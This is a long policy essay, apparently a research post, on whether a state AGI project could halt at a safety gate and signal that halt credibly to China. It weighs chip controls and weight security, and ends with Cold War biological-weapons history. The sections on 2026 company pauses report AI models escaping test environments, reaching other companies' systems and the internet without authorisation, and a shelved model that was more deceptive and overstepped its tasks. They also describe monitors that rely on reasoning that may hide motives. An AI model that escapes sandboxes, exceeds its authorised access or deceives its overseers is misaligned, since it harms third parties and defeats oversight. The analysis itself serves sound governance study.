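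A better test began on November 19, 2026, when a new rule required licenses for data centers abroad that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Z.AI had already missed a November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation.

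If the whole Chinese industry slowed to half speed, the lead in the example would double to between eight and 20 months. But the predictions come from unnamed people days after the rule took effect, and companies hoping for relief have reason to sound desperate. Longer intervals between releases also may not mean slower progress, since each release could be a bigger step. Z.AI has already partly adapted. In the same week it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says can match others about three or four times its size because of its design.

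Chip controls have two further advantages for a government planning a halt. A thief can copy model weights quickly but needs many chips to run the model widely and train its successor, so a chip shortage limits the damage from theft. A leader with far more compute could also regain some ground after resuming, which might let it keep a smaller reserve. Controls first imposed in an emergency would come too late to provide either advantage, because a rival can keep using its existing chips for years.

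### Protecting the weights

Much less public evidence exists on how well model weights can be protected. A successful theft might remain secret, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organization RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. This is one of the better arguments for a state project, which could use security clearances, guarded sites and counterintelligence that a company lacks.

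Theft by employees is the hardest part of the problem. In May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the change came about a week before the company announced the protections the standard called for. Anthropic considered the change minor, but Greenblatt was not so sure, because the public did not know how many employees had such access. A state project would face the same temptation to redefine its security standard when strict compliance threatened the schedule.

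State control would not entirely prevent leaks. The Manhattan Project had military guards, censored mail and a secret site in New Mexico, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely followed the American design. An AGI project would have to guard information that is far easier to carry out than a factory or a supply of plutonium.

A halt might even increase the risk of theft. The project's best model would stay unchanged for months while outside researchers came in to study it, which would give spies more time to steal it. A stolen copy would also match the leader's best model for as long as the halt lasted, whereas in an active race it would soon fall behind.

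### Objections to relying on a lead

Even a well-protected lead may be too short to solve the safety problem. The roadmap for Plan C says that the plan does not ensure a high degree of safety and that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends the plan only as the best use of limited time. A project can therefore use the length of its usable lead to set a review date for a halt, but fixing the safety problem may take longer.

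Leaders may also prefer to reach AGI sooner rather than use their lead for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead automatically produces more safety, partly because winning is worth the same however soon it happens. A real president might want the economic and military benefits of AGI before the next election, or want a bigger lead. The roadmap predicts that companies will push capabilities past the points where they ought to pause. Anthropic's clause about less careful rivals does not apply while the company is ahead, but being ahead does not give the company a reason to stop.

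The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent here too, because it continued after the race that justified it had ended. When the papers from Strasbourg showed that Germany had no bomb, one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, but the project did not slow down. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The case is not a direct test, because the war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue and no safety gate required it to stop.

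Trying to gain a lead can also push the rival to work faster, a feedback loop that Abraham and colleagues describe. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and a crash program would extend that to ten. If China responded by working 50% faster, the lead would fall to 6.7 months, slightly less than before the program began, and both countries would be closer to the dangerous stage.

How strongly China responds is uncertain. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies, and to seize the initiative in AI. That fits a government reacting to American pressure, but China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls and would probably have made some of the same investment without them.

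Some ways of securing a lead provoke rivals more than others. A crash program brings the danger sooner for everyone. Chip controls slow China down but also give it a stronger reason to replace American suppliers, which could weaken the controls over time. Better security for model weights preserves a lead without speeding up either country, so a government that expects to need a halt has good reason to start with that.

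## What AI companies did when they paused in 2026

No government is known to have stopped an AI project at a safety limit, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons while competing hard with each other. These pauses are the closest cases of a developer giving up part of its lead. A few months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a written promise to stop.

### Anthropic's narrower promise

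In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This safety gate called for a unilateral halt, but with the exception for less careful rivals that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

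The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on February 24, 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

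In the first, Anthropic is in the lead. It has, or will very soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

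Anthropic's policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation a state AGI project would most likely face. Even the first promise is hard to trigger, because Anthropic puts no number on "significant" and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A government facing a secret Chinese project would have even less information.

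Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The same concern makes states reluctant to stop. Anthropic (2026) also cited three practical difficulties: capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

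Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but its results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, which was practical at that level. A president whose safety gate required a halt would give up far more under the same uncertainty.

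SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 for the 2023 policy to 1.9 for the new one, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a summary on a teaching site. Anthropic defends the change by saying it could instead have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. That would have been worse, and a narrow promise that a company keeps is worth more than a broad one it breaks. But the change is also a clear example of the time-consistency problem, because Anthropic made the promise when the dangerous models were years away and withdrew it as they came closer, before it had ever had to stop. It revised the policy four more times by July, and that month's version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

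### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI also had a gate in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards as soon as a model in development reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of senior staff advises on safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Two events led to the pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. On August 7, it determined that Astra, a model in development, might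 have reached the Critical level in cyber capability. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

The two weeks were only part of the slowdown. OpenAI had already stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and then decided job by job which could resume. Many jobs involving Astra were still paused when OpenAI published the post, and it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, with no end date, pending more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. Of everything OpenAI stopped that summer, this run most resembles a halt at a safety gate, because resuming it depended on how the model behaved as well as on the systems around it.

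The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, a cost that OpenAI will not pass on to customers. After a top-priority alert, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, as with Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority, doubt leads to a stop. But the monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) noted that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives.

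OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the gate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported the company's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, and the new requirements OpenAI announced in August were stricter. Still, both companies changed their written limits when their models got close to reaching them, one by adding precautions and the other by dropping a promise to stop.

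### Anthropic's partial pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused some training after all.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, after models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The company also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks while it built a system to monitor them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or install a better monitor. Training outside these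 environments could continue, so the pause was much narrower than a halt.

The dates suggest some of this training was already paused on August 14. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can close some environments without thinking its whole program should stop. But outsiders could not have known Anthropic had stopped anything until it told them.

The post also describes a longer, less dramatic interruption in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. Training continued during the freeze. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and the reassigned teams could return to their old work only after meeting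 set criteria.

These are small safety gates, and Anthropic's account includes one failure. Automated monitors sometimes correctly flagged a flawed environment, but a human reviewer with a long queue dismissed the warning as a false alarm. The gate failed without a competitor or president overruling it.

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

On September 20, one of OpenAI's models found a way around the company's internet restrictions during training. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the affected run, decided not to restart it, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

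IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then widened the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to all their use with tools. The company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which turned out to be false. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It also expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

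This pause was the broadest and the only one that clearly covered both training and internal use. It was stricter than a halt in one respect, because it also stopped evaluations, which are part of safety research. A project cannot simply exempt its safety researchers if running the model at all is dangerous.

The pause was also short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from September 20 to October 1. Since the company stopped one run before the others, the full stop probably lasted less than 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed once OpenAI had tightened its security and cut frontier training off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on October 23, reports that the company had its strongest models attack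 the new defenses, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A state project could presumably build the same switch, but it would still need someone willing to give the order and keep it in force.

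In the other September decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI gave up the launch because of how the model behaved, without waiting for anyone outside the company to be harmed. But withholding a release does not halt development, and a state project might not plan to release its model at all.

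### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, between the first incidents and the first announced pause, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

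*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. None of them promised to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause then but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

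Critics objected to hearing this from the people doing the work. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main complaints, including that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. O'Callahan (2026), who also signed, answered the first complaint in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writing that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing.

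The signatories answered the second complaint by pointing to competition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". That soon proved too strong, when OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, with no agreement between them and no government program to help. The critics were right that companies can stop by themselves for a short time, but the pauses did not test whether a company could stay stopped for months while its rivals passed it.

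Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which can prevent rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back. If so, the companies had a legal reason to involve the government.

### What rivals did, and what staff feared

Neither company made its pause depend on the other's. Their August pauses probably overlapped, but each was repairing its own systems after its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that both were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Meta, which had disclosed an incident in early August, is not known to have paused in return. In September Amodei publicly proposed slowing down and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, but this did not lead to a joint halt.

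*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, December 1, 2026) described OpenAI's plan for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The company said its own pauses had hurt its competitive position. It wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify where the threshold would be or what would count as passing.

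Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

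The account relies on insiders and does not show how many employees held each view. If it is accurate, the companies were approaching the situation a state project would face, with a powerful model in internal use, serious doubts about it, and no release to cancel.

### What carries over to a state

The pauses are good evidence that a developer in a race can stop for a few weeks, but weak evidence about longer stops. OpenAI paused twice in three months without a secure lead, and Altman said the first incident had forced it to. For the American project with an eight-month lead, a complete two-week stop would use up about 6% of the lead. In that example, the shorter repair would take six weeks, three times as long as OpenAI's August pause, and the longer one would take two years, 52 times as long.

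The work that ended the pauses was also unusually well defined. OpenAI could close a gap in its network, then test the repair by attacking the system. A safety team that does not know why a model hides its abilities has no comparable test, so it cannot tell the president when work will resume. OpenAI had a problem closer to that with its largest run, which was on hold in August until there was better evidence of alignment.

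Companies and governments also lose different things by stopping. The policy writer Dean Ball argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a company must recover the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces its income. A state project can continue without sales. But OpenAI's public products kept running throughout its September pause, whereas a state project might exist only to build the capability it had paused. A government may also fear that a rival's success would leave it defenseless, a fear companies do not share. President Trump, asked about AI in the week of OpenAI's second pause, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

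Some of the pressure that helped the companies stop would be weaker in a secret program. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company, which detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already left. Researchers with security clearances can also resign, but they cannot explain why in public or take their work to a rival.

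Each company announced its own pause and decided for itself when to end it. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigate its July incidents, and gave it eight weeks, access to additional transcripts and permission to question employees about confidential matters. But METR was investigating what had gone wrong, and nobody had the job of confirming that training had stopped. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. The US government could impose the same rules and inspectors on all American companies, but no authority above the United States and China could do the same for them.

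There would be better evidence for a long halt if a developer stopped its most advanced training for several months over an unexplained problem in a model's behavior, let outsiders check that it had stopped, and did not resume when a rival released something better. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had written down the condition for resuming beforehand and left it unchanged after failing to meet it the first time. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead could partly test this, but only if the company announced that the promise had taken effect and how large it thought its lead was.

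## Signaling a halt from inside a classified program

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses, their employees might have told reporters if the announcements were false. A classified state project would forbid its staff to speak and close its data centers to visitors, so China could not see that work had stopped.

China would learn little from an announcement alone, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same one. In the worked example, both kinds of government gain about the same from being believed. If State A puts its own risk of catastrophe at 20% and honestly wants a reciprocal halt, its payoff rises from 0.682 to 0.817 when the rival believes it and stops, a gain of 0.135. If State A puts its risk at 15% and plans to keep training in secret, its payoff rises from 0.722 to 0.85 when the rival is fooled into stopping, a gain of 0.128.

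### What makes a signal costly

To be believed, the honest government needs a costly signal, an act that a state intending to cheat would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send one. Leaders can tie their hands, so that they suffer politically if they later break their word, or they can sink costs by taking the loss up front. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. A president could tie hands by promising on television not to resume training without the safety board's approval, or sink costs by canceling a half-built data center and paying off the contractors.

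If a signal imposed the same loss on both kinds of government, that loss would have to be more than 0.128 to deter a cheating state and less than 0.135 for an honest one to accept it. That range is so narrow that an honest state should look for signals that would hurt a cheating state more than they hurt the honest state itself. Leaving chips idle is one such signal, since an honest project has already decided not to train on them.

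*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Installment costs, such as leaving chips idle month after month, build up over time, and a state may later stop incurring them. Reducible costs come at the start, and a state can recover them by keeping its promise. A government could, for example, hand chips to a neutral country that would return them only if the halt lasted until an agreed date. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a promise or threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Governments may judge differently from experimental subjects, but the result suggests that a series of small sacrifices might not persuade anyone.

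Fearon's theory is mainly about threats. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, deals with the opposite problem of convincing a suspicious rival that a state means no harm. Kydd finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Suppose the United States shut down a fifth of its training capacity for three months and invited China to do the same. If a government bent on winning would not risk that much, the offer would give China some evidence that the United States prefers cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of these effects. But the theory predicts reassurance only between states that both prefer cooperation, and a rival that would rather win can believe the signal and exploit it.

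A president who feared a public fight might want to signal a halt in secret. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that states can send believable messages through covert acts, and they examine Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, lists their three reasons for believing such acts: the acts use up resources, risk escalation, and expose a leader to trouble at home. In the AI case, the president might halt the project quietly and let Chinese intelligence discover its canceled chip orders.

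O'Rourke objects that open action usually carries more of all three costs, so a rival might take secrecy as a sign of weak commitment. The theory is also about resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a conflict. It applies poorly to restraint because spies can detect weapons arriving in Angola more easily than they can confirm that nobody is training a model.

When a state signals by revealing secrets, it loses the advantage of keeping them. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a hidden military capability when they could replace it with another and when the rival might struggle to counter it. A new training method meets neither condition, because the project may have no substitute and China could copy it. A test that catches models hiding their abilities is safer to reveal, because knowing about it would give China little advantage in the race.

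### Nixon's halt and the Soviet expansion

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, though his order still allowed defensive work, including any study of offensive uses that defense required. The United States destroyed its agents and munitions in front of American and foreign reporters, began turning its main laboratory, Fort Detrick, over to cancer research, and invited the Soviet Union to come and look.

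The Soviet Union responded by expanding its own secret program. The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In April 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, after the two superpowers had removed on-site verification from the British draft. Slides from a book presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland, conclude that a state cheated on the treaty for 18 years.

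Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's order to halt the American biological weapons program an important factor. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the Soviet program, all of whom had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. A reporter from *Science* noted that the conversion to cancer research had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it.

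This evidence is weaker than it looks. Petrovsky came months after the decision to expand, so his visit could not have caused it. The briefings show what the KGB wanted scientists to believe, and according to CISSM's slides, the speakers never produced any evidence. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American program had ended. That is an inference from their access, but military intelligence did often exaggerate American strength to win money for weapons.

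The Americans also could not disprove the suspicion. Soviet officials could say that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. In 1970 an American military journal had published an article on "ethnic weapons", meaning agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed this one did too. If an American general's essay about winning the AGI race appeared during a halt, Chinese analysts might make the same mistake.

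American intelligence may have made the suspicion worse. From about 1965 the United States fed the Soviets false information about its biological weapons, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. According to CISSM's slides, the operation added a claim after Nixon's announcement that the United States was keeping a covert offensive program. The operation ended only in mid-1971, after someone at an FBI briefing for State Department officials alerted the National Security Council. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been too clever.

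The deception's effect is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book. The timing fits, since the operation ended only months before the expansion. But according to CISSM's slides, there is no trace of the deception in the available Politburo documents or in accounts of the scientists' 1971 proposal for the new program, and no informant had heard of it. This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because most of the relevant archives remain closed.

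The expansion has simpler explanations. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that his country's leaders would pay more readily for weapons than for medicine. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons program, had colleagues who considered it useless. Both men had reason to claim that the Americans were still working on such weapons. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the scientists' sales pitch, the military's appetite for new technology and the good chance of keeping the program secret. Distrust of Nixon is not on the list, though the sales pitch included the claim that the American effort continued.

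CISSM's slides also raise the possibility that Soviet leaders believed Nixon and saw a chance to gain an advantage while the American program was halted. On the available evidence, ambition and opportunity explain the decision better than sincere disbelief, and the accusation of American cheating helped win support for it. None of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had the clearance to know the leaders' reasons, so this explanation is only the more likely one.

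The American case is discouraging for a halted AGI project because the rival could have responded the same way whether or not it believed the halt was real. A rival that thinks a halt is fake keeps racing, and one that believes it may speed up to take the lead. The United States also gave up fairly little, since its officials had decided that biological weapons lacked military usefulness and it had nuclear weapons to rely on. Stopping an AGI project would mean giving up more, which would make it a stronger signal, but the rival would also have far more to gain by exploiting it.

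A secret AGI project would probably have a deception program to mislead foreign spies about its progress, and only a few officials might know what false information China was receiving. Before the president announced a halt, someone with access to both programs would at least need to end any false stories of continued training that would contradict the announcement.

### Signals a halted project could send

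A signal is more useful if it reveals few secrets, is hard to reverse quickly, and would greatly disadvantage a project that was only pretending to halt. No action available to an AGI project meets all three criteria well.

| Signal | What a cheat would pay to fake it | Secrets it gives away | How fast the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public presidential order | Little, unless someone exposes the lie | That the project has hit a serious problem | Within a day, possibly in secret |
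| Statute | The effort of deceiving Congress, or of bringing members into the secret | The project's outline and legal limits | Weeks or months, or less if the law allows waivers |
| Idle chips | The lost training, or the price of a hidden duplicate | Roughly how much compute the project has | Hours |
| Chips reassigned to outside users | The lost training, plus the cost of getting the chips back | Roughly how much compute the project has | Months, if contracts or distance prevent a quick return |
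| Visibly low power use | The same as for idle chips | The size and location of the site | Hours, though observers might notice |
| Invited inspectors | A high risk of exposure at the sites they enter | Equipment, security and perhaps methods | A day, but everyone would see them leave |
| Shared test results | Little, if it has a dangerous model anyway | What the model can do | Training could resume at once, but the information is out |

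A presidential order to halt is the easiest signal to fake because a second, classified order could exempt part of the project. It is uncertain how much such a lie would hurt a president at home. A statute is more credible because more people would have to keep the secret and Congress could cut off the money. China could not respond with an equally credible statute because it has no independent legislature.

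The project could make a more physical commitment by idling its chips. Suppose it owns $20 billion worth of chips with a useful life of four years, and keeps a fifth of them for safety research. Idling the rest wastes about $333 million a month. An honest government and a cheating one both lose that money, but the cheating one must also give up the training it had planned or spend $16 billion on hidden replacement chips.

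An honest government can reduce its loss by leasing the chips to hospitals and universities for a year. A cheating government would still lose the use of them, so the signal is just as strong and less is wasted. Sending the chips to data centers in a neutral country would make them even harder to recover, but would also make it harder to resume work after the safety team had solved the problem.

A rival can observe a site's electricity use more easily than what its chips are computing. Turning off four-fifths of the chips should cut the site's demand sharply. China would then know that this site was mostly idle, but not whether another site was active. Judging a halt by power use would also penalize large safety experiments, because a project running them would draw as much power as one that was cheating.

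Inspectors would make a secret restart much riskier. The United States could expel them in a day, but China would treat the expulsion as a warning, whereas it might never learn that a president had secretly revoked an order. The value of a visit depends on what the visitors are allowed to see. Petrovsky's complaint in 1972 was perhaps partly for show, but the tour of a half-converted building gave him some grounds for it.

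The visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites in the 1990s show how a host can frustrate inspection. According to CISSM's slides, Soviet officials lied about what the first visitors saw in 1991. Under a 1992 agreement with the United States and Britain, Russia promised access to its military laboratories too. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and rules first and demanded visits to American medical laboratories overseas. Russia never opened the military sites. If the United States offered access without asking for anything in return, it would avoid such disputes at first, but a reciprocal halt would require visits in both countries.

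Interviews with staff might not settle much either. At Vector, a Soviet virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to CISSM's slides. Others heard that it was civilian or defensive. An AGI project could likewise tell most of its researchers that they were running safety tests, and they would repeat this to inspectors in good faith. Even diplomats can pass on lies. In 1990, when an official brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, the Soviet reply to an American and British protest, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

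Unlike the other signals, test results are no evidence of a halt, because a government could share genuine results while it continued training.

Leased chips and inspectors are probably the best combination. The leases make secretly resuming more expensive, and the inspectors make China more likely to notice. Neither rules out a hidden site, which a determined cheat would have prepared before announcing the halt.

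### The disclosure dilemma

Hastings-Woodhouse's "US pause" depends on showing China evidence that a model is dangerous. But if the model is alarming because it can do a year of AI research in a month, the same evidence would show China that this valuable capability is within reach. China might also be able to tell from the results which approaches had worked.

The United States seems to have helped the Soviet Union's active biological weapons program by being open about its own abandoned one. After giving up its program, the US declassified many of the documents. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb packed by the dozen into a larger one, closely resembled an American design in those papers. In 2001 the US government moved to reclassify many documents, but it could not recall reports that had circulated for more than 35 years.

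Secret advantages, once exposed, can also take years to rebuild. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret, and the Soviets did so. Green and Long also warn that a rival is likely to disbelieve a claim to a secret capability if no evidence supports it. The project must therefore choose between a vague warning, which China may dismiss as a trick to slow it down, and a detailed one that helps China catch up.

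A detailed warning can help a rival more when the rival is further behind. If China is two months from building a similar model, the evidence can save it two months at most. If it is eight months away, a hint that lets it skip three months of failed experiments would cut the lead to five. Disclosure therefore helps the rival least when the race is close, which is also when a government is least willing to halt.

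### Sharing less than everything

Evidence that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested gives away less than a demonstration of its skill at AI research. But it may also alarm China less, because deception by a weak model is not much of a threat. The project would need to show that the model was both capable and hard to control, while revealing as little as possible about how it became capable.

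Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a government need not choose between fully concealing a weapon and fully revealing it, since it can show what the weapon does while withholding the technical data. The United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but misled them about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. But false details that protect an aircraft would ruin a safety warning, because China would have good reason to reject the entire warning if it caught one lie.

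The United States could share the test instead of the model. If China ran the test on its own systems and found the same deception, it would no longer have to trust American results. The United States would also benefit from a more careful rival. In the worked example, cutting the rival's risk from 30% to 5% adds 0.015 to State A's payoff if State A continues to race, and 0.045 if it has used most of its lead on a halt. But Chinese developers could train their models to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem, or they could fix it and move faster. If their models were too weak to show the problem, they might conclude that it was specific to American models.

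A trusted third party could help with that last difficulty. Scientists from a neutral country, or experts each government picked from the other's list, could run agreed tests on the American model at a closed site and report only the results. China would get independent evidence without seeing the weights or the training methods.

The scientists would need enough access to rule out a staged demonstration, since a government could deliberately train a model to misbehave. That access would expose secrets to them and make them targets for every intelligence service interested in the project. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for one side or the other. Even a convincing report would show only that the model was dangerous on the day of the test.

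These arrangements would be hard to improvise after a gate had triggered. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project prepare diplomatic plans in case it discovers an unacceptable risk, and work with other countries on verification standards in advance. If Chinese scientists had helped design the test before either country knew the result, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a bad result as an American invention.

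## How rivals could check that each has stopped

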